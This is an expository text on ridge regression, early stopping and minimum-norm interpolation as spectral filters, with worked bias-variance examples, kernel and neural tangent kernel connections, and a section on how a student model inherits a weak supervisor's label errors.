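# Early stopping, ridge regression and minimum-norm interpolation as spectral filters

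## Least squares, label noise and the training Jacobian

Ridge regression, early stopping and minimum-norm interpolation are three ways of fitting a linear model to noisy data. Ridge regression penalises large coefficients. Early stopping halts gradient descent on the training error before it converges. Minimum-norm interpolation chooses the shortest coefficient vector that fits the training data exactly. Numerical analysts, statisticians and machine-learning researchers arrived at these methods separately, but all three are spectral filters. The training data define a set of perpendicular directions, and a spectral filter keeps some fraction of the ordinary least-squares fit in each direction, depending only on how much the data vary along it.

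### The linear model

Suppose there are n training examples, each with p numerical features and one label. Stack the features as the rows of an n-by-p matrix X and the labels in a vector y. The model is

y = Xβ₀ + ε,

where β₀ is the unknown vector of true coefficients and ε is label noise: random error in the training targets, independent from one example to the next, with mean zero and variance σ². The noise need not be Gaussian. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, assume only its mean and covariance, and they allow X to be any fixed matrix at all.

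Least squares picks the vector b that minimises ‖y − Xb‖². Setting the gradient to zero gives XᵀXb = Xᵀy. If no feature is an exact linear combination of the others, the only solution is β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The weak point is the inverse, as Hastie (2020) explains in *Ridge Regularization*. If XᵀX has a zero eigenvalue, the inverse does not exist, and if it has an eigenvalue close to zero, the inverse has a very large one. An eigenvalue of XᵀX close to zero means that some combination of the features hardly varies across the training set.

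### A picture with two features

Suppose two thermometers hang in the same room, and their readings are the features for predicting a third quantity. Each reading is scaled to mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.98. Plotted against each other, the training inputs form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. Their variance is 1.98 in the direction v₁ = (1, 1)/√2, where both readings rise together, and 0.02 in the direction v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, where one rises while the other falls. The data therefore contain plenty of information about how the third quantity changes along v₁, but almost none about how it changes along v₂.

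The singular value decomposition finds directions like these for any matrix. Dolean and Tabeart (2026), in *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications*, stress that it always exists, which is not true of an eigendecomposition. It expresses X as a sum of simple pieces,

X = ∑ √(n s_i) u_i v_iᵀ.

The v_i are perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per feature, and the u_i are perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per training example. The singular values are √(n s_i), where the s_i are the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix XᵀX/n. For centred data, s_i is the variance of the training inputs along v_i.

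Equivalently, Xv_i = √(n s_i) u_i, so moving the coefficients one unit along v_i changes the n training predictions by a vector of length √(n s_i). With a hundred readings from the thermometers, the singular values are about 14.1 and 1.4. Raising both coefficients by a given amount therefore moves the predictions ten times as far as raising one and lowering the other by that amount.

### Why least squares magnifies noise

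Putting the decomposition into the least-squares formula gives

β̂ = ∑ (u_iᵀy / √(n s_i)) v_i.

Each term takes the part of the label vector that lies along u_i and divides it by the singular value, which converts a change in predictions back into a change in coefficients. For the signal this is exactly right, because multiplying β₀ by X had introduced that same factor. The noise never passed through X, and the formula divides it all the same. Substituting y = Xβ₀ + ε gives

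v_iᵀβ̂ = v_iᵀβ₀ + u_iᵀε / √(n s_i).

Since u_i has length one, u_iᵀε has variance σ² for every i, so the estimate along v_i is correct on average and has variance σ²/(n s_i). Dolean and Tabeart give an example in which a singular value is 0.001, so a noise component of size 0.001 shifts the corresponding coefficient by 1.

For the thermometers, with σ² = 1 and n = 100, the variance is about 0.005 along v₁ and 0.5 along v₂, a ratio of 99. The sum of the two coefficients has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and their difference has one of 1. If the true coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5, fits of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each only one standard deviation away. Collecting more readings shrinks both variances but doesn't change their ratio. It would take 9,900 readings to determine the difference as precisely as 100 readings determine the sum.

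Spectral filters multiply the i-th term of the sum by a shrinkage factor g(s_i) between 0 and 1. In ridge regression and early stopping, this factor is near 0 where s_i is small, which reduces the noise but adds some bias.

When p exceeds n, at least p − n directions have s_i = 0. The training inputs do not vary along these directions, so moving the coefficients along them changes no training prediction, and infinitely many coefficient vectors fit equally well. Leaving these directions out of the sum gives the shortest such vector. The estimate therefore omits any part of β₀ that lies in them, which Hastie counts as a further source of bias. This bias would exist even if the labels had no noise.

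### Three measures of error

How much the badly determined difference matters depends on what the fit is for. Ali and colleagues distinguish three measures, each averaged over the label noise with X held fixed. In the table, x₀ is a new input, C is the population covariance of new inputs, and Ĉ is the sample covariance XᵀX/n. The last two columns apply to plain least squares with independent features.

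| Error | Definition | Least squares | Thermometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter error | E‖β̂ − β₀‖² | (σ²/n) ∑ 1/s_i | 0.505 |
| In-sample prediction error | (1/n) E‖Xβ̂ − Xβ₀‖² | σ²p/n | 0.02 |
| Out-of-sample excess risk | E(x₀ᵀβ̂ − x₀ᵀβ₀)² | (σ²/n) tr(Ĉ⁻¹C) | 0.02 if C = Ĉ |

Parameter error gives every direction equal weight, so nearly all of the 0.505 comes from v₂. In-sample error weights each direction by s_i, which cancels the division by s_i, so every direction contributes σ²/n however small its singular value. Nearly redundant features therefore don't increase the in-sample error of least squares, because the large coefficient error lies in a direction in which the training inputs barely vary.

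Excess risk is the expected squared error on new inputs beyond that of the best predictor in the model. The error against a new noisy label is larger by σ², which no method can remove. Excess risk weights the error in each direction by the variance of the new inputs in that direction. Suppose the sun falls on one thermometer in later readings, raising the variance along v₂ from 0.02 to 1. The contribution from that direction rises from 0.01 to 0.5, and the excess risk rises from 0.02 to 0.51, with no change in the fitted coefficients.

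The sunlight example involves a change in the data source, but the same mismatch can arise without one. A finite sample can have less variance along some direction than the population does. Least squares then divides by the sample variance, while new inputs vary according to the population variance. With two features and a hundred examples, the sample and population covariances nearly agree. When p is close to n, they can differ greatly, and low in-sample error is then poor evidence of low excess risk.

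### Kernels as linear regression on many features

A linear model must be linear in its coefficients, but its features can be any functions of the raw input. If z is a single number, linear regression on the feature vector h(z) = (1, √2 z, z²) can fit any parabola. The inner product of two such vectors is h(z)ᵀh(z′) = (1 + zz′)², which can be computed with one multiplication, one addition and one squaring, without forming the features.

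A kernel is a function k(z, z′) that equals an inner product of feature vectors in this way, and a kernel method is linear regression on those features, carried out entirely through the kernel. This is possible because the ridge and minimum-norm solutions are linear combinations of the training feature vectors, b = Xᵀα. Any part of b perpendicular to all these vectors would make b longer without changing any training prediction, so the solutions have no such part. Predictions therefore have the form f(z) = ∑ α_j k(z, z_j), where the z_j are the training inputs. As Hastie notes, the fitting needs only n-dimensional calculations with the kernel matrix K = XXᵀ, however large p is. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−a‖z − z′‖²), p is infinite.

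The same spectral analysis applies to kernel regression, because K/n has the same non-zero eigenvalues s_i as XᵀX/n, and its eigenvectors are the u_i. *Spectral Algorithms for Supervised Learning* (Lo Gerfo, Rosasco and colleagues, 2007) describes regularised kernel regression as a filter on the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix and associates the small eigenvalues with oscillating behaviour. For kernels, the poorly determined directions are therefore typically the oscillating components of the fitted function.

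### The training Jacobian

A neural network f(z; θ) is not linear in its p weights θ. Close to the starting weights θ₀, though, a first-order expansion makes it approximately so:

f(z; θ₀ + b) ≈ f(z; θ₀) + ∇f(z; θ₀)ᵀb,

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, use this expansion to connect networks with linear regression. The right-hand side is still a nonlinear function of the input z, but it is linear in the weight change b, and the gradient plays the part of the feature vector. These features are random, because θ₀ is. They are also very numerous, one for each weight.

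The training Jacobian is the n-by-p matrix whose rows are the gradients of the model's outputs on the n training inputs with respect to its p parameters. In a linear model, it is X. Training the linearised network on squared error is therefore the earlier regression problem, with the Jacobian as X and the labels minus the network's initial outputs as y. The kernel matrix XXᵀ is then the neural tangent kernel.

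The network f(z) = a·tanh(wz) has a single hidden unit, and both its weights start at 1. The row of its Jacobian for an input z is (tanh z, z/cosh² z), which is (0.291, 0.275) at z = 0.3. If all the training inputs lie between −0.3 and 0.3, the two columns are almost identical, as the thermometer readings were. Raising a and w together changes the outputs, but raising a while lowering w barely changes them, since the output is roughly awz for small inputs. Least squares on this Jacobian would therefore determine the sum of the two weight changes well but their difference badly.

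The approximation holds only while the weights stay near θ₀, a regime known as lazy training. Hastie and colleagues caution that networks generally learn their features during training, which could significantly change how an interpolating fit behaves.

### Where the spectral view came from

Much of this theory began with integral equations. A typical problem is recovering a sharp image from a blurred one. Blurring shrinks fine detail, so undoing the blur magnifies any measurement error in that detail. The continuous version has infinitely many singular values, which tend to zero, so the exact inverse amplifies some errors without limit. Mathematicians call such problems ill-posed. In 1951 Louis Landweber proposed solving them by an iteration that is, in modern terms, gradient descent on the squared error. In the early 1960s Andrey Tikhonov and David Phillips added a penalty on the size or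 roughness of the solution. *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration* (Strand, 1974) studied how a generalised Landweber iteration responds to each singular function separately, and derived a way of designing the iteration to shape that response. In statistics, Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard arrived at Tikhonov's penalty through a different problem, proposing ridge regression in 1970 to deal with correlated predictors. Early stopping entered neural-network practice around 1989, when Morgan and Bourlard found that it worked well for neural networks.

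Learning theory took up the connection in the 2000s, and *Learning from Examples as an Inverse Problem* (De Vito, Rosasco and colleagues, 2005) was among the works that made it explicit. The correspondence is not exact, because a classical inverse problem has a known operator, whereas in learning the operator must also be estimated from a random sample of inputs. *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, 2007) dealt with this by comparing two gradient-descent paths from the same starting point. The path that uses the true distribution converges to the best predictor, while the one that uses the sample often ends at an overfitted function. The paths separate as training goes on, and stopping early limits the gap. The paper also describes ridge regression and early stopping as low-pass filters, meaning that both mostly keep the directions with large eigenvalues.

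In *On regularization algorithms in learning theory*, Bauer, Pereverzev and Rosasco (2007) extended the guarantees to essentially every linear regularisation scheme in the inverse-problems literature. They proved that each scheme gives a consistent learning algorithm, meaning that its error tends to zero as the sample grows. Lo Gerfo and colleagues started from the filter function and recovered ridge regression, principal component regression and a form of boosting as special cases.

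Researchers in this literature aimed to stop short of an exact fit. Yao and colleagues described the usual endpoint of training on a sample as an "undesired overfitting solution" that matches the training points but has large errors elsewhere. Researchers began to study that endpoint in its own right after Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that standard deep networks can fit even completely random labels. Networks that fit their training data exactly often still predict well. Hastie and colleagues studied minimum-norm least squares because it is simple enough to work out exactly when an interpolating fit can predict well.

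## Bias and variance of a spectral filter

Every spectral filter trades bias against variance separately in each direction. With the training inputs fixed, its expected error follows from a few lines of algebra.

### The error along one direction

Write θ_i = v_iᵀβ₀ for the true signal along v_i. The least-squares estimate in that direction is θ_i + u_iᵀε/√(n s_i), and a spectral filter multiplies it by the shrinkage factor g(s_i). The algebra is tidier in terms of the residual filter ψ(s) = 1 − g(s), the fraction of the signal not yet fitted. Subtracting θ_i leaves the error along v_i:

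v_iᵀ(β̂ − β₀) = −ψ(s_i) θ_i + (1 − ψ(s_i)) u_iᵀε / √(n s_i).

The term in θ_i is the bias, and it is the same for every draw of the noise. The term in ε has mean zero and variance (1 − ψ(s_i))² σ²/(n s_i). Squaring the error and averaging over the noise removes the product of the two terms. Since the v_i are perpendicular unit vectors, the squared length of β̂ − β₀ is the sum of the squared errors along them:

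E‖β̂ − β₀‖² = ∑ θ_i² ψ(s_i)² + (σ²/n) ∑ (1 − ψ(s_i))² / s_i.

This is the parameter error of any spectral filter. Directions with s_i = 0 have ψ = 1, so they contribute their whole signal to the bias and nothing to the variance. Ali and colleagues give the same expression for ridge regression and gradient flow, differing only in ψ.

The in-sample prediction error, which weights each direction by s_i, is ∑ s_i θ_i² ψ(s_i)² + (σ²/n) ∑ (1 − ψ(s_i))².

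### New inputs mix the directions

Excess risk depends on the population covariance C, whose eigenvectors generally differ from the v_i. If d = β̂ − β₀ is the error in the coefficients, the squared prediction error on a new input averages to dᵀCd. Expanding d along the v_i gives

excess risk = ∑_i ∑_j ψ(s_i) ψ(s_j) θ_i θ_j (v_iᵀCv_j) + (σ²/n) ∑_i [(1 − ψ(s_i))² / s_i] (v_iᵀCv_i).

*Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (Cheng, 2026) gives this in matrix form for a general filter. The variance is still a sum over single directions, because independent noise has uncorrelated components along different u_i. The bias now has cross terms, because signal left unfitted in two directions produces correlated prediction errors whenever new inputs covary along them. The cross terms vanish if C and the sample covariance share their eigenvectors.

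Because of the cross terms, leaving some signal unfitted can be better even without noise. Suppose new inputs have variance 1 along v₁, variance 0.1 along v₂ and covariance 0.2, and a filter leaves a signal of −0.5 unfitted along v₂. If the filter fits v₁ perfectly, the squared bias is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. If it leaves 0.1 unfitted along v₁, the squared bias falls to 0.01 + 0.025 − 0.02 = 0.015, because the two prediction errors partly cancel. If θ₁ were negative, the same reduction would require a negative ψ(s₁), which means overshooting the least-squares estimate.

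Ridge regression with a slightly negative penalty overshoots in this way. Cheng simulated negative, zero and positive penalties on 400 random training sets per setting, with very little label noise. Which of the three was best depended on the spectrum, the sample size and the directions that contained the signal.

The excess-risk formula needs the eigenvectors of the actual sample. Predicting its value from C alone is a problem for random matrix theory.

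### A table of filters

The methods differ only in ψ.

| Method | ψ(s) | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | λ/(s + λ) | penalty λ |
| Gradient flow | e^(−ts) | stopping time t |
| Gradient descent | (1 − ηs)^k | step size η, k steps |
| Iterated ridge | (λ/(s + λ))^k | penalty λ, k passes |
| Principal component regression | 0 if s > ρ, 1 otherwise | cutoff ρ |
| Minimum-norm interpolation | 0 if s > 0, 1 if s = 0 | none |

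Iterated ridge fits a ridge regression, then repeatedly fits another to the residuals and adds it to the total, for k passes in all. Each pass multiplies the unfitted signal by λ/(s + λ). With λ = k/t, the residual filter is (1 + ts/k)^(−k), which is ordinary ridge at k = 1 and tends to the gradient flow filter e^(−ts) as k grows. Principal component regression is least squares on the directions whose eigenvalue exceeds a cutoff. Minimum-norm interpolation is principal component regression with zero cutoff, and also the limit of ridge as λ → 0 and of gradient flow as t → ∞. It fits the labels exactly only if the features are rich enough, but the filter is the same either way.

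For ordinary settings (a positive penalty, and a step size no larger than the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue), every g in the table lies between 0 and 1 and never decreases as s grows. Kim, Fu and colleagues (2026) call these monotone shrinkage filters in *Principal Component Regression Dominates All Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression*. They list popular algorithms that fall outside this class. Gradient descent with momentum is a spectral filter, but its factor can exceed 1 and need not increase with s. Single-pass stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter separately, are not spectral filters.

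### Three directions worked through

This example has three directions with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01, a true signal of 1 in each, and σ²/n = 0.01, as with 100 examples and unit noise variance. Plain least squares has variance 0.01, 0.1 and 1 in these directions, respectively. Each cell below shows squared bias plus variance.

| Method | s = 1 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 | Parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
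| Minimum norm | 0 + 0.010 | 0 + 0.100 | 0 + 1.000 | 1.110 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 0.000 + 0.010 | 0.008 + 0.083 | 0.250 + 0.250 | 0.601 |
| Gradient flow, t = 100 | 0.000 + 0.010 | 0.000 + 0.100 | 0.135 + 0.400 | 0.645 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.5, k = 200 | 0.000 + 0.010 | 0.000 + 0.100 | 0.135 + 0.401 | 0.645 |
| Iterated ridge, λ = 0.02, k = 2 | 0.000 + 0.010 | 0.001 + 0.095 | 0.198 + 0.309 | 0.611 |
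| Principal components, ρ = 0.05 | 0 + 0.010 | 0 + 0.100 | 1.000 + 0 | 1.110 |

Nearly all the differences come from the weakest direction, s = 0.01. Ridge keeps half of the least-squares estimate there and flow keeps 63%, so flow has less bias and more variance. At s = 0.1, ridge still removes 9% of the signal, while flow removes almost none. Principal component regression has the same total error as minimum norm because signal and noise happen to be equal at s = 0.01, so dropping that direction adds 1 to the bias and keeping it adds 1 to the variance.

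The advantage of shrinkage is much smaller for in-sample prediction. Weighting each direction's contribution to the parameter error by s gives a prediction error of 0.030 for minimum norm, 0.024 for ridge and 0.025 for gradient flow. A fourth direction with signal 1 and s = 0 would add 1 to the parameter error of every method.

### The best factor for one direction

Suppose someone knew the signal along v_i and could choose the factor there freely. Write w_i = σ²/(n s_i) for the variance of plain least squares in that direction. The quantity to minimise is (1 − g)² θ_i² + g² w_i, and setting its derivative to zero gives

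g* = θ_i² / (θ_i² + w_i) = R_i / (1 + R_i), where R_i = n s_i θ_i² / σ².

R_i is the signal-to-noise ratio of the direction. The best factor is one half when R_i = 1 and 0.99 when R_i = 99. With the best factor, the error is θ_i² w_i/(θ_i² + w_i), which is smaller than both the error θ_i² from dropping the direction and the error w_i from keeping it whole. It is at least half the smaller of the two, so choosing the better of these two options for each direction would give at most twice the ideal error.

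When there is any noise, the factor that minimises the parameter error is always below 1. Shrinking the least-squares estimate by a small fraction ψ adds ψ²θ_i² to the squared bias but removes about 2ψw_i from the variance, and the reduction in variance is larger when ψ is small enough. This argument does not carry over to excess risk, where the cross terms can make a factor above 1 better.

In the three-direction example, the best factors are 0.990, 0.909 and 0.5, the same as those of ridge with λ = 0.01, because the signal is the same size in every direction. If θ_i² = τ² for all i, then g* = s_i/(s_i + σ²/(nτ²)), which is the ridge factor with λ = σ²/(nτ²). The signals need only be equal in size on average. Ali and colleagues treat β₀ as random, with mean zero and the same variance τ² in every direction, and show that this λ minimizes ridge's average parameter error and average excess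 risk, whatever the population covariance. They found no comparable formula for the best stopping time.

### Why no single family suits every target

Real targets seldom spread their signal evenly. As the θ_i vary, the best factors can take any values from 0 up to 1, independently of one another, so with p directions they fill a p-dimensional box. A family with one tuning parameter covers only a curve in that box, because setting the factor in one direction fixes it in all the others. For example, ridge with a factor of 0.5 at s = 0.01 must have a factor of 0.91 at s = 0.1, even if the target has no signal there.

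Choosing g freely would not fully solve the problem either, because any spectral filter applies the same factor to two directions with the same eigenvalue, even if one contains all the signal and the other contains none.

The next table uses the eigenvalues and noise from the example but changes the signal. Each method uses its best possible setting for that signal, though nobody would know this setting in practice.

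| Signal at s = 1, 0.1, 0.01 | Ideal factors | Ridge | Gradient flow | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.601 | 0.601 | 0.610 | 1.110 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.101 | 0.182 | 0.134 | 0.110 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.500 | 0.592 | 0.610 | 1.000 |

When the weakest direction holds no signal, the hard cutoff is nearly ideal and ridge is the worst of the three. With ridge, suppressing the noise at s = 0.01 requires raising λ to 0.036, which also shrinks the useful direction at s = 0.1 by about a quarter. When all the signal lies in the weakest direction, the ideal factors are 0, 0 and 0.5. These rise as the eigenvalue falls, so no filter that is nondecreasing in the eigenvalue can match them.

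The second row is a small example of a known weakness of ridge. In a direction with s much larger than λ, ridge leaves a fraction of about λ/s unfitted, so the squared bias falls only as λ². Flow leaves e^(−ts), which shrinks faster than any power of 1/t. The difference matters for smooth targets, whose signal is concentrated in the strong directions. *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work on kernels in fixed dimension found that, for targets up to a certain smoothness, the error of both methods can fall at the best possible rate as the sample grows. For smoother targets, ridge misses the best rate, an effect known as saturation, while flow can still attain it.

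No family is ideal, but some are better than others. In the table, principal component regression is never worse than the best monotone competitor by a factor of two or more. Kim and colleagues prove a similar general result for random inputs. If the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded, well-tuned principal component regression has an excess risk within a constant factor of that of every monotone shrinkage filter. A constant factor still allows a gap such as 0.60 versus 1.11.

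### Label errors that are not independent noise

So far we have assumed that label errors are independent across examples. Such noise spreads its energy evenly over all n directions of label space, so with 100 examples and three features, only about 3% of it lies in directions the model can fit. Correlated errors can be concentrated in far fewer directions. If they have mean zero and covariance matrix Ω, the variance formula still holds with u_iᵀΩu_i in place of σ² in direction i.

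The fitted values of a spectral filter are Xβ̂ = ∑ g(s_i) u_i (u_iᵀy), so an error in y along u_i is multiplied by g(s_i) in the predictions. In the three-direction example, independent noise has an expected squared length of 100 and adds 0.021 to the in-sample error of ridge at λ = 0.01. An error vector with the same squared length but a fixed direction would add an amount that depends on that direction.

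| Direction of the label error | Ridge, λ = 0.01 | Gradient flow, t = 100 | Principal components, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along u₁ (s = 1) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Along u₂ (s = 0.1) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Along u₃ (s = 0.01) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Perpendicular to all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entries are g(s_i)², the share of the error's energy that reaches the predictions, ignoring its interaction with the bias. Every filter passes an error along the strongest direction almost unchanged. With ridge, nearly fifty times as much energy reaches the predictions from such an error as from independent noise of the same total size.

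Suppose graders score written answers and tend to give long answers too many points. Length varies a lot between answers, so the error lies along a high-eigenvalue direction. Algebraically, the error is Xδ for some coefficient vector δ, and the labels are

y = Xβ₀ + Xδ + ε = X(β₀ + δ) + ε.

The graders' labels are the same as those unbiased graders would have given if the true coefficient vector were β₀ + δ, so any given filter produces the same estimate in both cases. A filter that shrinks the graders' bias also shrinks the real signal in that direction by the same factor. More data from the same graders reduces the variance from independent noise as 1/n but does not change δ.

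Apart from the independent noise, the error along v_i is (1 − ψ(s_i))δ_i − ψ(s_i)θ_i, where δ_i = v_iᵀδ. Its square contains the cross term −2ψ(s_i)(1 − ψ(s_i))δ_iθ_i, so when δ_i has the same sign as θ_i, it exaggerates the signal and offsets some of the shrinkage.

### What a student inherits from a weak supervisor

Structured label error is unavoidable when one model learns from the outputs of another. In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger student model trains on labels from a weaker supervisor and sometimes becomes more accurate than the supervisor. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, ask which supervisors a given student should learn from. Their student can be any fixed linear learner, such as ridge, early stopping or the hard cutoff on a fixed set of features. They derive the student's exact error for squared loss and unlimited inputs.

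Let f_i be the component of the true function along the i-th spectral direction, e_i the supervisor's error there, and g_i the student's shrinkage factor. These are components of functions, so their squares add up to a mean squared prediction error. The student's error is

∑ [g_i e_i − (1 − g_i) f_i]².

Expanding the square gives the error the student would have had with clean labels, plus the sum of g_i² e_i², where e_i is the supervisor's error in direction i, minus twice the sum of g_i(1 − g_i) e_i f_i. The student therefore reproduces the supervisor's errors in the directions it fits strongly and removes most of the error in the directions it shrinks.

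The cross term vanishes for every target and every supervisor only if the learner is an orthogonal projection, which for a spectral filter means that every factor is 0 or 1. A student with a hard cutoff inherits all of the supervisor's error in the directions it keeps and none of the error in the others. It has lower error than its supervisor exactly when the error it discards has more energy than the true signal it discards. For ridge and early stopping, the cross term can make wrong labels better for training than correct ones. Li and Cai give a one-dimensional example in which the true value is 1 and the factor is one half. With clean labels, the student predicts 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25, but with a supervisor that outputs 2, the student predicts exactly 1.

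The three-direction example shows how this can reverse a ranking of supervisors. The true coefficients are all 1 and the population variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so the components f_i are 1, 0.32 and 0.1. The student uses ridge regression with λ = 0.01.

| Supervisor's error | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in the strongest direction | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| 0.4 in the weakest direction | 0.160 | 0.023 |
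| −0.4 in the weakest direction | 0.160 | 0.063 |

The most accurate supervisor produces the worst student. The other two supervisors are equally accurate, but one has an error with the same sign as the signal, which offsets some of the shrinkage.

Li and Cai prove that measuring accuracy in more detail would not rule out such reversals. They consider a hard-cutoff student that learns from a weighted average of supervisors. Even when the size of every supervisor's error and the inner product of every pair of errors are fixed, the student's error can take any value from its clean-label error to that error plus the full squared error of the average, given enough dimensions inside and outside the student's subspace. Choosing weights to make the average as accurate as possible can therefore be arbitrarily worse for the student than choosing the best weights for the student, measured by the excess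 over its clean-label error.

Unlabelled data also cannot show whether a student will improve on its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two targets and one pair of supervisors whose outputs are the same under both. Under one target, the squared error of supervisor 1's student is 3 lower than its supervisor's, and under the other it is 1 higher. The results are reversed for supervisor 2. Only clean labels can show which case applies, but a few may be enough. For a fixed noise level and well-behaved candidate students, the expected increase in error from choosing imperfect weights is at most proportional to (m − 1)/N, where m is the number of supervisors and N the number of clean labels, regardless of how many features the student has.

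All the experiments in the paper are synthetic, so how often accuracy is misleading in practice remains an open question. In one, Li and Cai generated 2,000 sets of ten supervisors and ranked the supervisors in each set by accuracy and by value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when errors pointed in random directions and 0.34 when the share of error inside the student's subspace varied widely between supervisors. The theory also assumes that the student is linear in its labels and that its penalty or stopping time is chosen in advance. Retuning the student for each supervisor violates these assumptions, and so does fine-tuning a network enough to change its features.

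## Ridge regression and minimum-norm interpolation

Ridge regression chooses the coefficient vector b that minimises

(1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²,

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty on long vectors. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution.

### From the penalty to the shrinkage factor

Setting the gradient of the ridge objective to zero gives

(XᵀX + nλI) b = Xᵀy.

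The matrix on the left has eigenvalues n(s_i + λ), all at least nλ, so it is invertible even when some features duplicate others or p exceeds n. Ridge therefore always has exactly one solution, as *Lecture Notes on High Dimensional Linear Regression* (Quaini, 2024) proves.

To find it, take the component of both sides along v_i. Since Xv_i = √(n s_i) u_i, this gives n(s_i + λ) v_iᵀb = √(n s_i) u_iᵀy, and hence

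v_iᵀb = [s_i / (s_i + λ)] × u_iᵀy / √(n s_i).

The last fraction is the least-squares estimate along v_i, so ridge's shrinkage factor is g(s) = s/(s + λ). Ridge keeps half of the least-squares estimate where s = λ, 91% where s = 10λ, and 9% where s = λ/10.

In the two-thermometer example, the eigenvalues are 1.98 and 0.02, so a penalty of λ = 0.02 multiplies the sum of the coefficients by 0.99 and their difference by 0.5. If noise has produced a least-squares fit of (1, 0), ridge changes it to (0.745, 0.245). The two coefficients move towards each other, while their sum hardly changes.

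A value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing how the objective and the features are scaled. Many texts, including Quaini's notes, omit the factor 1/n from the objective, so their penalty parameter equals nλ in the notation used here. Converting a temperature feature from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies its spread by 1.8, so a coefficient 1.8 times smaller has the same effect on predictions. Least squares makes the same predictions in either unit, but ridge does not, because it penalises the smaller coefficient less. Quaini recommends standardising the features before fitting.

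### Bias and variance as the penalty grows

With ψ(s) = λ/(s + λ), the parameter error along v_i is

λ²θ_i² / (s_i + λ)² + (σ²/n) s_i / (s_i + λ)².

The first term is the squared bias, which rises from 0 towards θ_i² as λ grows. The second is the variance, which falls from σ²/(n s_i) towards 0. Each cell of the table shows squared bias plus variance for the three-direction example, in which every direction has a signal of 1 and σ²/n = 0.01.

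| λ | s = 1 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 | Parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 0.010 | 0 + 0.100 | 0 + 1.000 | 1.110 |
| 0.001 | 0.000 + 0.010 | 0.000 + 0.098 | 0.008 + 0.826 | 0.943 |
| 0.01 | 0.000 + 0.010 | 0.008 + 0.083 | 0.250 + 0.250 | 0.601 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 + 0.008 | 0.250 + 0.025 | 0.826 + 0.008 | 1.126 |
| 1 | 0.250 + 0.003 | 0.826 + 0.001 | 0.980 + 0.000 | 2.060 |

As λ increases, ridge regression shrinks the weakest direction first. At λ = 0.1, it removes nearly all the noise and signal in that direction, but only 9% of the signal in the strongest direction.

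The error along v_i is smallest when the filter factor is the ridge factor with λ = σ²/(nθ_i²). As λ increases, this error therefore falls until λ reaches that value and then rises, whatever the eigenvalue. So if there is any label noise, some positive penalty gives a lower parameter error than least squares for every target.

### The best penalty when no direction is special

If the signal has the same variance τ² in every direction, the best ridge penalty is σ²/(nτ²). A Bayesian argument shows why. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we believe β₀ to be Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ² = r²/p in every direction, so that its expected squared norm is r². Suppose the label noise is Gaussian too. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a coefficient vector b given the labels is proportional to

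exp( −‖y − Xb‖²/(2σ²) − p‖b‖²/(2r²) ).

Taking minus the logarithm and multiplying by 2σ²/n turns this into the ridge objective with penalty

λ* = σ²p / (r²n).

Ridge with this penalty therefore finds the most probable coefficient vector. The posterior is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean, which has the lowest average squared error of any estimator. For any new input x₀, the ridge prediction x₀ᵀβ̂ is likewise the posterior mean of x₀ᵀβ₀, so λ* is best at every input, and hence for any distribution of new inputs.

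For parameter error, a little algebra gives the same answer without assuming Gaussian distributions. Ali and colleagues use an argument due to Lee Dicker. Replace θ_i² by its average, r²/p, which equals σ²/(nλ*). The average error in a direction with eigenvalue s is then

(σ²/n) × (λ²/λ* + s) / (s + λ)²,

and putting everything over a common denominator confirms that

(λ²/λ* + s) / (s + λ)² = 1/(s + λ*) + s(λ − λ*)² / [λ*(s + λ*)(s + λ)²].

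The first term on the right does not depend on λ. The second is never negative, and it is zero when λ = λ*. So λ* is best for every s, and therefore for the sum over directions. Without the Gaussian assumptions, λ* is still the best penalty for ridge, but another kind of estimator may do better.

The second term is also the extra error from using a wrong penalty. In the three-direction example, λ* is 0.01, and doubling or halving it raises the error by about 10%.

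The best penalty, λ*, depends on the noise variance σ², the sample size and the average signal per direction, r²/p, but not on the eigenvalues. Doubling the sample size halves λ*. Doubling p while r² stays the same doubles λ*, because each direction has half as much signal. In practice r² and σ² are unknown, so λ has to be chosen using the data.

### When the target favours some directions

The formula can give a poor penalty when the signal is uneven across directions. In the thermometer example, the true coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5, so the signal lies entirely along v₁. With r² = 0.5, σ² = 1 and n = 100, the formula gives λ* = 0.04 and the parameter error is 0.061. That is far below the 0.505 of least squares, but a penalty of about 0.2 reduces it to 0.0125. There is no signal along v₂, so the error there keeps falling as λ grows. The error along v₁ is lowest at λ = 0.02, so a single λ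 has to compromise between the two directions.

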